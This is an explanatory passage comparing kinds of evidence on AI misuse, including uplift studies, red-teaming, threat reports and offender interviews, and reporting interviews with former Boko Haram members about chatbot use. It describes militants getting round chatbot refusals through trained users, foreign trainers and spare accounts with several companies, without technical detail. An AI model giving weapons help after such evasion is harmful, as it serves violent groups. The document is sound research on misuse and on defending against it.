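# What real offenders show about AI misuse, compared with uplift studies and red-teaming

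## What kinds of evidence are there about AI misuse?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) excludes accidents and incompetence because they lack intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) also requires that the use go against the developer's wishes. A government that builds its own model to persecute a minority therefore commits misuse under the first definition but not the second.

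A malicious user is someone who uses an AI system to cause serious harm or prepare for it, such as an extremist, a fraudster or a state hacker. Field researchers study real malicious users through interviews, court files, forums, seized devices or account records. Experimenters and testers work with stand-ins, who are volunteers or the testers themselves playing the part. Findings from both groups inform the same decisions about AI safety, although the two groups rarely observe the same thing.

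### Five ways to investigate one question

Suppose someone wants to know whether chatbots make a violent group more dangerous.

Researchers can interview former members of a group about how it used AI. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher on technology and terrorism, did this with former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement based in Nigeria. According to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), her interviews covered who introduced militants to AI, how it entered their daily operations and how they worked around the measures against misuse. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), an article on the site of a Maryland state security centre, Juelich says she had spent almost a decade on the case and still had to build a lot of trust before people would talk. Interviews can reveal motives, quarrels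 inside the group and who taught whom, which server logs don't record. But memory and self-interest affect the answers, and the interviewer has no comparison group that differs only in its access to chatbots.

A prosecutor's evidence against a suspect may include a seized phone, saved chatbot conversations, receipts and location data. Much of it is dated, so investigators can tell whether the suspect asked the chatbot a question before or after a purchase. The prosecutor has to prove what the defendant did and intended, but usually not that the defendant would have failed without AI, so a court may never look into that. Court files also cover only people the police caught, and they can appear months or years after the events.

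AI companies can look for misuse in their own users' accounts. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, based one analysis on 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Automated systems and human investigators had identified the accounts, and the company produced a summary of each. A threat report is a company's published description of malicious accounts that it found and closed. The company's staff can read requests and answers word for word, which an interviewer almost never can, but they mostly can't see what the user does after the chat. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that threat actors typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different AI models at different points in an operation. One company may therefore see only part of an operation.

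An uplift study tests whether access to AI helps people do a harmful task. Researchers can't run this experiment on real terrorists, so they recruit volunteers and set them a safe task that resembles part of the harmful one. They randomly give some volunteers an AI system and the rest only other resources, such as web search. Because the groups are random, a gap in their results too large to be chance is good evidence that access to AI affected performance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most such studies will draw on college students, who are likely to be highly motivated and already familiar with AI systems. Someone also has to watch the volunteers directly while they work, both for safety and to collect data.

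Red-teamers test the AI system rather than study the group that might misuse it. They pose as members of the group, try to get harmful help from the system, and record what they obtained and how long it took. Benchmarks are a more mechanical version of this, in which researchers give many models the same fixed set of prompts and score the responses in the same way. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) considers automated tests broad and reproducible, but limited as models of real misuse, in which people try something, look at the result and try again.

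Other investigators never meet a suspect. Criminologists can read what offenders write to one another. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from over 15 years. It focuses on the cybercrime underground and leaves out state hackers and serious organised crime. Security companies examine computers after a break-in and use the traces left behind to infer what the attacker did.

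### The steps from intent to harm

Each kind of evidence covers part of the same sequence. Someone wants to do harm, starts using AI, gets an answer despite the safeguards, becomes more capable as a result, acts, and succeeds. Anderljung and Hazell describe a shorter version, the "Misuse Chain", in which an actor acquires capabilities and carries out the misuse, which then causes harm.

A group can fail to adopt AI in the first place because its members lack phones or an internet connection, distrust the product, or have nobody who can show the others how to use it.

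The next obstacle is the model's safeguards, which are measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help, such as training that makes it refuse, filters that block a request or a reply, and account bans. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. The control a developer keeps depends on how it released the model. The developer of a hosted chatbot can update filters, watch for suspicious use, close accounts or shut the service down. An open-weight model is published for download, and Zhang points out that anyone can then copy, alter and redistribute it out of the developer's sight. Nobody can recall it, and because there is no account to ban, a company's threat reports will not cover someone who runs it on a private machine. Evidence about that person has to come from them, their device or their victims.

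A chatbot's answer makes a user more capable only if it is correct, the user can follow it, and it adds to what the user already had. Acting on the answer then takes things no chatbot supplies. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of an AI-designed toxin, which is a problem only if someone can also obtain the physical ingredients, produce it and distribute it. Even a completed act may cause no harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes the harmful use of AI from the initial harm and the later impact. One of its examples is training against phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal information such as passwords. If a company's staff recognise an AI-written phishing email, the company loses nothing even though AI was misused.

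People do not always take these steps in order. Someone may have used a chatbot for schoolwork for years before wanting to hurt anyone, and a group whose first attempt fails may ask the chatbot again.

Red-teamers and benchmark designers observe whether an answer gets past the safeguards, and sometimes how good it is. They assume a user who has already decided to do harm and started using AI. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model's knowledge, its resistance to repeated pressure, and how usable its output is once it complies. It assumes an adversary with general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field and no laboratory. According to *FUSE*, such tests do not measure realised harm, which also depends on the user's intent and the setting.

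What a test result means depends partly on the adversary the testers assume, and developers assume very different ones. Among the company safety policies that Zhang compares, Amazon's refers to "a non-subject matter expert" in its passage on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The AI company Magic, writing about cyberattacks, describes someone at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Several policies don't specify an adversary. The number of attempts a tester allows is also an assumption about the adversary, since making a hundred attempts takes more time or money than making five.

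A red-teamer who obtains harmful help from a model has shown that someone can obtain it, but one who fails has shown only that they did not manage it in the time allowed. Google DeepMind's paper calls it naive to argue that outsiders cannot cause a real harm if the developer's own staff cannot cause a harmless imitation of it, because a bad actor may put in much more effort. In HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich wants models tested against trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) objects that many evaluations send a model one static prompt, when real adversaries hold a conversation. It also cites research suggesting that tests of what models can do may overestimate the risk, because they ignore costs, barriers to entry and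 whether a scheme works at scale.

Experimenters observe how much AI increases people's ability, which everyone else mostly has to infer. But they give volunteers the goal and the AI system, and replace the harmful act with a written plan or a safe laboratory exercise. Interviewers and prosecutors deal with real intent and real acts, and prosecutors often know whether the act succeeded. An AI company sees the user's exchange with the model but has to guess the intent from the wording.

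### Use, help and necessity

People who discuss AI misuse publicly often conflate three claims: that AI was part of a crime, that it helped the offender, and that the harm would not have happened without it.

A saved conversation makes it easy to establish that an offender used AI, but in many other cases it is hard. The security company Sophos (2026) reports that AI assistance is often invisible in the technical records investigators collect after an attack. It describes one case as unusual because the attackers' development framework was still on a device its staff could examine. Counts of confirmed AI use are therefore probably too low.

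Showing that AI helped means showing uplift, which is how much better, faster or more reliably a person does a harmful task with AI than with the other means open to them. That requires a comparison with what the same person would have achieved without AI, which nobody can observe directly because one person cannot carry out the same plot both ways. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) value uplift studies because the control group stands in for the missing case. They note that red-teaming often lacks the controlled structure needed to estimate cause reliably.

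Field evidence that a group got better results after adopting AI does not establish that AI caused the improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that, in ordinary organisations, the people who adopt AI may be more motivated than those who do not, and other things may change at the same time. The same problem arises when an armed group acquires chatbots, drones and a new instructor in the same year.

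The result of an uplift study depends on what AI is compared with. Most studies compare it with web search, but an armed group may also have veterans, manuals and suppliers, so this comparison could overstate what a chatbot adds for them. For an isolated teenager it may be about right. Web search is also becoming harder to separate from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, points out that search engines increasingly have AI built in, and that control participants may turn to a chatbot after hours. Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines* finds that the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute links it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI, when it uses the word at all, means differences between versions of a model.

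Saying that an offender needed AI is a stronger claim than saying that AI helped him, and how much it helped is a separate question from whether he needed it. A competent bomb-maker might save weeks by using a chatbot but would have carried out the attack anyway, while a hesitant beginner might get only one small piece of help but would have given up without it.

Proving that a single plot depended on AI is nearly impossible, but across a population the question becomes how much AI raises the risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term marginal risk for the extent to which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, sketch how a developer could estimate something similar. Their attackers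 are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer first estimates how likely a novice is to succeed without the assistant after a given amount of time, and how long novices will keep trying. An assistant that answers everything lets novices succeed sooner. Safeguards slow them down again, and the developer estimates that delay from how long red-teamers took to evade the safeguards. The added risk is the difference in risk between a world with the safeguarded assistant and one without the assistant.

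The weak point of such a model is its estimate of how willing novices are to keep going. Neither red-teamers nor paid volunteers can provide evidence of this, so the developer has to rely on expert judgement. Interviews and court files are better sources on how long real offenders persist.

### The methods side by side

| Method | People observed | What it measures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
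| Interviews | Former members and offenders who agree to talk | Motives, uptake of AI, daily use, perceived benefit | A comparison without AI; a full check on memory |
| Court records and seized devices | People whom police caught and prosecutors charged | Intent, saved conversations, acts, outcomes | Undetected users; whether AI changed the outcome |
| Criminal forums | People who post | Interest, complaints, claimed uses over time | Silent users; proof that posters did what they describe |
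| Threat reports | Holders of accounts that a company detected | Requests, answers, patterns of use | Other companies' models, private copies of open-weight models, later events |
| Investigations of break-ins | Attackers, through their traces | Tools and actions on the victim's systems | AI use that leaves no trace |
| Uplift studies | Volunteers, often students | Performance with AI against performance without it | Real intent, uptake, persistence and harm |
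| Red-teaming | Testers, often experts | Whether a system gives harmful help, and after how much effort | Whether a malicious user would try, persist or benefit |
| Benchmarks | Nobody | Knowledge, refusals and answer quality across models | Usually, a user who adapts and tries again |

Every method in the table that relies on real offenders is subject to selection bias, the distortion that arises when observed cases differ from unobserved ones. The direction of this bias is often hard to guess. A careful offender who runs an open-weight model offline will not appear in any threat report and may never reach a court, which makes AI look less useful to criminals than it is. Someone who asked a chatbot for help, got nonsense and dropped the plan is also unlikely to appear in a court file, which makes AI look more useful than it is.

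## How do researchers reach offenders, and how far can their accounts be trusted?

Criminologists have interviewed offenders for about a century, and the doubts they raised early on also apply to a former militant talking about ChatGPT. *Learning about crime from criminals* (Bernasco, 2010) traces the method to Chicago sociologists who published the life stories of young delinquents around 1930. One of them, Ernest Burgess, asked in 1931 whether the writer of such a story was telling the truth, and whether anyone knows the causes of their own behaviour well enough to explain it. He wanted researchers to check each story against official records and with relatives, gang associates and probation officers.

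### How researchers gain access

Researchers have no list of terrorists or fraudsters to sample at random, so they start wherever they can find some. Around Lake Chad, they can recruit through defector programmes, which take in people who leave Boko Haram and prepare them for civilian life. *Maximising Impact of Defection Programming in the Lake Chad Basin* (Berks, Breitung and colleagues) describes several such programmes. One of them, Nigeria's military-led Operation Safe Corridor, had handled more than 2,000 people by February 2025. It admits only men who surrendered voluntarily and whom screeners judged to be low-risk. Researchers who recruit there will meet few of the people the screeners considered dangerous, and may therefore miss whoever ran the group's technology.

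Bukar, Hoechner and colleagues relied on local contacts instead for *Is Education Haram?*, their study of what former Boko Haram members thought of Western schooling. Yagana Bukar, a long-term resident of Borno State, knew people in the local vigilante forces, and the first interviewees led the team to others. The team spoke to 45 former members in guesthouses, on a university campus and in camps for displaced people. It mostly interviewed whoever was available that day, because announcing a return visit was risky.

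Prisoners are easier to find than active offenders, but Center for Problem-Oriented Policing guidance warns that they are in a sense the "failures", the criminals who got caught. Wright, Decker and colleagues (1992), in *Snowball's Chance in Hell*, recruited 105 active burglars in St Louis without going through prisons, police or probation officers. They reached them through an ex-offender who still had ties to the underworld. They learned the burglars' slang, promised confidentiality and got the local police to agree not to interfere. Moran's review of the resulting book, *Burglars on the Job*, describes the recruiter as a former thief in a wheelchair, known as Street Daddy, with a solid reputation on the street.

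Charities and survivor networks often introduce researchers to people who have escaped from scam compounds, where gangs hold workers and make them defraud strangers online. Exit programmes, which help people leave extremist movements, do the same for former extremists. Staff in these organisations vouch for the researcher and decide whom to introduce. They may well prefer people who are coping, or whose story suits the charity's cause.

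*Researching Extremists and Terrorists* (Carthy and Schuurman, 2023) shows how uncertain access to offenders can be. Sarah Carthy reached former IRA prisoners through another former member who now worked in education, and she noticed that interviewees took part almost entirely out of loyalty to this gatekeeper. When she tried to reach a fighter back from Syria through someone who barely knew him, he cancelled shortly before the interview. Bart Schuurman asked Dutch probation staff and municipal employees for introductions over several years but got no interviews, usually because the staff worried about how their clients would react. Writing directly to former right-wing extremists worked much better, particularly after he replaced a long list of privacy guarantees with a short note proposing a call.

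### From conversations to findings

In snowball sampling, researchers follow referrals from one interviewee to the next. This tends to keep them inside one circle of acquaintances, who may all have had the same instructor or used the same chatbot. In purposive sampling, researchers decide beforehand what kinds of people they need and pick contacts who can lead to them. For a study of AI in an armed group, that might mean commanders, propagandists, and ordinary fighters who never used a chatbot. Neither method gives every member a known chance of selection, so neither can support a claim such as "40 per cent of the group used AI".

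Most of these interviews are semi-structured, meaning the interviewer asks everyone the same core questions but can follow up on anything unexpected. Carthy and Schuurman begin with small talk because people who feel at ease find it easier to discuss consent and recording.

Afterwards the researchers code the transcripts, labelling each passage by its content, for example "used AI for translation" or "the answer was wrong". They may stop recruiting once new interviews no longer produce new labels, a point called saturation. Reaching saturation shows little about offenders in general if the same gatekeeper introduced all the interviewees.

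A label such as "AI helped" takes judgement, so two people should apply it independently. The percentage of passages they agree on can overstate their consistency, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two coders read 100 passages, each marks 10 of them "AI helped", and they agree on 90 passages. If they had assigned the labels at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. Interviewees could still have lied even if kappa were 1, because it measures only whether the coders read the transcripts in the same way.

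Readers often cannot tell how carefully researchers did any of this. *Reporting Practices of Journal Articles that Include Interviews with Extremists* (Harris, Simi and Ligon, 2016) examined 48 articles, condensed into 41 entries to avoid counting the same sample twice. Three trained raters scored the same five articles with an agreement of 0.84, where 1 is perfect, and a single rater scored the rest. In 61 per cent of entries, the account of how researchers found their interviewees was minimal or missing. The same was true of the method of analysis in about 76 per cent of entries and of the study's limitations in about 80 per cent. About 39 per cent had little or no evidence to corroborate what interviewees said.

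First-hand material has at least become more common in terrorism research. Schuurman (2018), in *Research on Terrorism, 2007–2016*, reviewed nine terrorism journals and found that the share of research pieces with some primary data rose from 48.1 per cent in 2007 to 59.5 per cent in 2016. But he counted any use of primary data, so a ten-minute telephone interview counted the same as years of fieldwork.

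### What can distort an account

Offenders seem to remember what happened better than when it happened. van Gerwen compared convicted offenders' answers about marriages, divorces and births with official registers, and found them quite accurate on whether an event had taken place but less accurate on its timing. Timing often matters for claims about AI. If a group's attacks improved in March and its members discovered chatbots in May, a member who reverses the order will wrongly attribute the improvement to chatbots. Dated account logs or a seized phone can show which came first.

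Memories also become simpler and more fixed with retelling. Carthy interviewed a white nationalist and, years later, heard him reduce his whole story to "identity, meaning, looking for answers". Someone who has often told audiences that AI transformed his group may have stopped mentioning its failures, which would exaggerate its role. To counter this, Carthy asks unfamiliar questions, such as who the person would not want to hear their reasoning.

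Boasting can lead offenders to overstate or understate their use of AI. Moran reports that most of the St Louis burglars welcomed the chance to discuss their skills and achievements, and that appearing in a book, even anonymously, was a powerful acknowledgement of their competence. A recruiter might exaggerate his group's mastery of a new technology, while a hacker proud of his craft might not mention that a chatbot wrote half his code. Wright and colleagues took 70 of their burglars back to the site of a recent break-in and had them reconstruct it in detail. An interviewer could similarly ask a fraudster to go through his saved chatbot conversations and explain what he did with each answer.

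Offenders may also shift blame onto a chatbot. One who says that it talked him into a plan may be overstating its influence, and the full conversation would show whether he had raised the idea himself. Others could understate how widely AI was used. For example, a fighter could name a dead commander as the only person in his unit who used it. To check his account, the interviewer needs to question other members of the unit who do not know what he said.

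Hope of leniency more often leads people to play down their use of AI than to exaggerate it. Berks and colleagues explain that in Niger, voluntary surrender protects people from prosecution only if they have not committed war crimes or crimes against humanity. A defector there has good reason to admit using a chatbot to translate leaflets but hide using one to plan an attack. Moran thinks that prison inmates always suspect their words will reach officials and affect their chances of parole, whatever the researcher promises. Some people may exaggerate, hoping that information about a new threat will earn them goodwill. Interviewing people after sentencing reduces the problem, but files from a phone seized before the suspect had settled on a story are a better check.

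Payment tends to inflate claims, because interviewees can usually guess what the interviewer is looking for. A well-connected former neo-Nazi offered Carthy and Schuurman access to other former extremists under a contract that charged per interview. They declined, partly because people might exaggerate or invent things to keep researchers interested, and they have never paid interviewees. The St Louis team paid each interviewee $25. A small flat fee gives people little reason to embellish, but it may still attract impostors who repeat what they have read about AI in the news. Independent witnesses can at least confirm that someone belonged to the group and had the job he describes.

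Much of what members know about their own organisation is hearsay. Schuurman treats a terrorist's relatives as a primary source on their own experiences and a secondary source on anything they did not witness. The same distinction applies to a foot soldier describing what headquarters did with AI. He may repeat rumours of abilities nobody had, or he may know nothing about a small technical unit because people in illegal trades learn not to ask questions. Sandberg (2010) notes in *What can "Lies" Tell Us about Life?* that researchers commonly accept an answer once several interviewees repeat it, if there is no reason to suspect collusion. That condition is hard to satisfy with former extremists, who meet and swap stories. Three men repeating one commander's boast provide only one second-hand account, so the interviewer has to ask each of them what he personally saw.

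Language can make even honest answers inaccurate. "AI" may mean a chatbot to one person and a search engine, a translation app or a photo filter to another, which inflates estimates of adoption. But someone who used a chatbot inside a messaging app may never have heard it called AI. Bukar and colleagues let respondents choose between English, Hausa and Kanuri, and Bukar, who led the interviews, speaks both regional languages. Asking which app the person opened and what appeared on the screen also helps, as does keeping the original words beside the translation.

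"How did AI help you?" is a bad question because it assumes that AI helped. An interviewer can instead ask how the group prepared for something and see whether a chatbot comes up. Interviewers who want people to relax prefer an informal conversation, but Bernasco reports that the criminologist Henk Elffers argues for a strict protocol that tells them which questions to avoid. The interviewer's identity can also influence the answers. Bukar and colleagues acknowledge that their Western education may have affected how former members saw the research. The former members mostly spoke well of Western schooling, and some later asked Bukar for help with their own studies. An academic known for warning about AI could well get answers that agree with their views too.

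The hardest problem is that some offenders never appear in the samples. Bukar and colleagues interviewed no active members, and they think that former members who still sympathise with the insurgents are unlikely to have come forward. In St Louis, 44 of the 105 burglars had never been arrested for burglary, and these 44 offended more often, and had committed more burglaries in their lives, than those with arrests. If the same holds for AI, interviews with prisoners and defectors understate what the most capable users get out of it, although leaving out people who tried chatbots and gave up makes AI look more useful than it is. Checking what known offenders say can't fill these gaps, so researchers have to recruit outside the justice system, as Wright and colleagues did, and compare the results with AI companies' records of user accounts that police never linked to a crime.

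Repeat interviews help with several of these problems. The anthropologist Frank van Gemert, in a chapter that Bernasco summarises, observes that offenders fool researchers at first but can seldom keep up their lies under repeated observation. Lindegaard (2010), in *Method, Actor and Context Triangulations*, regards offenders' own perspectives as one-sided and therefore combined several methods, several people's versions of the same event and several settings. *A Guide to Interviewing Terrorists and Violent Extremists* criticises researchers for often accepting answers at face value.

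Researchers who study AI misuse have an advantage over those who study burglary, because the AI service may have kept a verbatim record of its exchanges with the offender. If several people shared a phone, though, the record does not show who was using it.

### Why believing that AI helped is weak evidence

An interviewee who is honest, has a good memory and wants nothing from the interviewer may still be wrong about how much AI helped him, because he has to imagine doing the same job without a chatbot.

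Experienced software developers misjudged how AI affected the speed of their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 programmers through 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took them 19 per cent longer with AI. They were professionals judging their own work within weeks or months of doing it, which are better conditions for an accurate account than any interview with a former fighter offers.

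People can misjudge quality as well as speed. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave an AI coding assistant to some participants and not to others. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

Newer models are much better, and the slowdown may well have disappeared, but there is less reason to think that people have become better at judging how they would have done without AI. Researchers also can't correct offenders' estimates by subtracting a fixed amount. The programmers were experts doing familiar work, whereas an offender asking about something new to him probably has more to gain from a chatbot and is less able to notice when it is wrong. He could also underestimate the help, for instance if he later comes to regard what he learned as his own knowledge.

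Offenders' statements are stronger evidence when they describe a specific change rather than an impression such as "It made us stronger." Other witnesses or the group's financial records could confirm a statement like "We used to pay a translator, and after that we stopped," although a free translation website might have had the same effect as AI.

Sandberg argues that criminologists worry too much about whether offenders tell the truth, since their stories reveal their values and, on an argument he takes from the criminologist Lois Presser, influence what people do next. This is persuasive for studying adoption. A fighter who wrongly thinks that a chatbot improved his planning may convince ten others to try it, and interviews are a good way to find that out. But the truth of his story matters a great deal when researchers want to know whether the chatbot did improve his planning.

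### Consent, safety and publication

Interviewees need to know what the researcher wants, what will happen to their words and what they cannot expect in return. Carthy and Schuurman tell people at the start that the project cannot benefit them personally. Many interviewees did not want to sign a consent form or be recorded, so Schuurman sent them a form he had signed himself, as a promise to protect them, and took notes by hand. When interviewees agreed to be recorded, the researchers deleted the recording after transcribing it, replaced names with pseudonyms and encrypted the files.

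The dangers vary by place. Carthy and Schuurman met former extremists online or in public places such as cafés, and for one project Carthy's supervisor confirmed the times and locations and debriefed her afterwards. In Borno, people remember the insurgents' targeted killings, and former members have reason to fear both the security forces and their old comrades. Bukar and colleagues promised not to share data with the state authorities or the security forces, and told respondents they were not looking for incriminating information.

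Researchers cannot always keep promises of confidentiality. The Belfast Project, based at Boston College, recorded former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland who believed that their interviews were confidential. Carthy and Schuurman recount that the project's leaders had failed to explain the limits of that protection, and that the authorities obtained recordings after subpoenas in 2011. The law may also require researchers to disclose what they learn. In the United Kingdom, section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to withhold, without a reasonable excuse, information that could help prevent an act of terrorism or catch someone responsible for one. To be honest with participants, researchers therefore need to state in the consent form what they would have to report.

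Carthy and Schuurman deal with this by advising interviewees not to reveal anything the authorities don't already know, and by not asking for details of specific crimes. That works for a study of why people join a movement, but it is awkward for a study of AI misuse, where the details of what someone asked the chatbot and then did are the best evidence of whether it helped.

A report that explained exactly how a group got useful answers would also show other groups how to get them. Researchers can instead name the kind of help, say whether it worked, and give the specifics privately to the AI company or a government body that can act on them. But then other academics cannot check the work. Carthy and Schuurman already have this problem with ordinary interviews, because they can seldom share transcripts. Even for the Dutch police files they used, other researchers must wait months for permission.

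## What did former Boko Haram members say about AI?

Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria about how the group used AI, meeting them face to face 57 times. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published her report, *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, on 10 July 2026. The title quotes a former commander. Earlier researchers had relied mainly on what jihadists post online, so they mostly found propaganda. Juelich's interviewees said the group used chatbots in its military work, with specialist staff, foreign instructors and rules about who could use them.

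Juelich uses "Boko Haram" for two rival factions. One, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), is part of the global Islamic State (ISIS) network. The other, JAS, is what many people mean by "Boko Haram". The conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced around 3.1 million, according to *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

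### The interviewees and the period they described

The interviewees were mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine, a US military publication on African security. They were well placed to know how the factions organised their use of AI, although 27 people cannot show how common it was across the whole movement. Juelich spoke to each of them about twice on average, which gave her a chance to return to earlier answers. The sample covers both factions, which are rivals and learned about AI through different contacts. Members of both said that their faction had an AI unit, and they are unlikely to have agreed on that story in advance.

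Press accounts differ on when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts them in 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while a France 24 article reproduced by MCAC dates the latest to mid-2025. Juelich herself dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026 in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026).

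The earlier years are when the events the interviewees described took place. In *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), a podcast with two American terrorism scholars, Juelich says that her material runs from 2023 to early or mid-2025. Only one militant could speak about AI use as recently as 2025, according to *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a report by the news agency AFP published by eNCA. Most of the evidence therefore concerns the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and the interviewees were recalling events from several months to about three years earlier.

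The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. DeepSeek is the least certain of these, at least as a tool the factions used regularly, because its chatbot became widely available only in January 2025, when nearly all the interviewees could no longer report on the group from the inside. The militant with knowledge of 2025 may have been the one who used it. Someone may also have tried an earlier, less familiar DeepSeek product, or heard about the chatbot from comrades who were still fighting. A simpler possibility is that an interviewee who left in 2024 picked up the name from the news before Juelich met him. The broader finding that the factions used several companies' products holds even without DeepSeek.

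### Training from abroad

Former ISWAP members said that foreign operatives came to their camps several times between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders about AI. Roughly 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters from across the faction's territory attended one session. A former member told Juelich that the trainers "assembled the top people in a room" and showed them on a big screen how the tools worked. The trainers taught commanders how to write requests and deal with refusals, and kept helping them online afterwards.

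*Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the operatives also supplied laptops with encryption software and a virtual private network, which hides where a user is connecting from. Islamic State contacts provided paid subscriptions too. Former JAS members said they had also received AI training, through other jihadist contacts.

Juelich thinks that armed groups share knowledge of AI through the same channels they have long used to share weapons skills, drone knowledge and battlefield tactics. That is plausible, but an experienced operative who visits a camp to teach commanders about chatbots can also answer their questions about weapons, so they may credit AI with some help that came from him.

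The report also says that similar training "has likely reached other affiliates" of Islamic State. This is an inference from the organisation's practice of sharing technical skills across its branches. Juelich interviewed only former members of the Nigerian factions, so the claim needs checking elsewhere.

### The AI units and their rules

Both factions set up AI units behind the front line. Former commanders said the units had between five and 20 members. According to CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*, the factions staffed them with trusted people from senior operational and technical jobs, including bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. The units questioned the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for the chain of command, trained commanders, and managed the accounts and subscriptions.

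A bomb-maker can recognise a poor answer about explosives and fill in what a chatbot leaves out. His results are therefore a bad guide to what a beginner could do with the same answer. They also make it hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed to any success.

Only commanders of middle rank or higher could use the chatbots. Juelich says in the podcast that the group had similar rules for phones and the internet, because it relies heavily on coercion and does not trust its foot soldiers. Ordinary fighters passed their questions up to a commander or the AI unit and received an answer. A fighter could therefore honestly tell an interviewer that a plan came from AI without having seen what the chatbot wrote.

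Under the same arrangement, a unit of ten people may hold a handful of accounts but advise hundreds of fighters, so the number of accounts an AI company bans would be a poor measure of how many people benefited from them.

HSToday argues that the units make AI use less dependent on any one member's knowledge, since the devices, payments and rules remain when someone leaves. But former members considered their shortage of technical experts the main limit on what they could do with AI. A faction that loses its few skilled users may therefore get much less out of the laptops and subscriptions it still has.

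### Uses before, during and after attacks

Before an attack, members used AI to plan, arrange logistics and hide their activities from the enemy. They also asked about explosive devices and weapons they had captured. During operations they asked how to adjust their tactics, and afterwards they asked what had gone wrong. One interviewee said that people consulted AI whenever they did not clearly understand something.

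The accounts of captured weapons are among the most informative because they include what the group did before it used chatbots. Boko Haram takes much of its equipment from soldiers and military bases, and some of it is unfamiliar to members. They used to contact people in the jihadist network, then wait for a reply or for a trainer to visit. With a chatbot, they could identify a weapon at the camp and learn how to maintain it. Members mainly reported saving time, though a web search might have saved some of that time too, since the group already had internet access. Juelich told AFP that step-by-step instructions and the ability to ask specific questions were new compared with the internet.

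The claims about explosives are more serious and harder to assess. A former JAS commander said AI advice had made the group's bombs more powerful. In the fuller quotation, the bombs had been weaker "but then they studied it", so the group combined the chatbot's advice with its own work. Estimating AI's contribution would require at least dated records of the devices and their materials, and knowledge of who else was advising the bomb-makers at the time.

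Drones raise a similar problem. Interviewees said that AI played a crucial part in arming them, but by Juelich's account, the group had experimented for a long time, searched the internet and received foreign help before a chatbot supplied specific answers that let it master the technique. The last piece of help before a breakthrough tends to get the credit, although it might have been useless without the earlier help. The Cipher Brief's *The Islamic State in West Africa Province is Growing in Strength* describes ISWAP's drone innovations as part of the tactical guidance it received from Islamic State's central organisation.

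Members also complained that AI gave false answers and said that they still had to "supplement with our brain". They told Juelich that people had died experimenting with explosives, apparently while following a chatbot's instructions. She could not establish whether the instructions were wrong or the people had followed them badly. One commander nevertheless praised AI for sparing the group dangerous trial and error: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." His remark is good evidence of why members trusted chatbots, but the deaths show that it is not evidence of how accurate the chatbots were.

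### How members dealt with refusals

The chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives, military information and attack planning, which interviewees regarded as an inconvenience. Trained users found ways past refusals, and when they could not, they asked the foreign trainers for help. The units also kept accounts with several companies, so a refusal or suspension by one did not necessarily stop them.

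Many of their requests would not have looked harmful, since a mechanic or a delivery firm might ask the same things about vehicles or logistics. But Juelich told AFP that the safeguards should have worked on the requests about explosives, and that they had not.

The interviews show that some members believed they could get past the safeguards, and some probably did. One former commander, apparently describing other people's skill, said, "Boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions." The success rate is unknown because nobody counted the requests, refusals and useful answers.

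Language probably explains little of their success. Bacon mentions early research in which models refused less often in Somali, a language with relatively little training data. But Juelich says that Boko Haram members apparently wrote mostly in English and Arabic, and safeguards are presumably strongest in English.

### The motorcycle jumps

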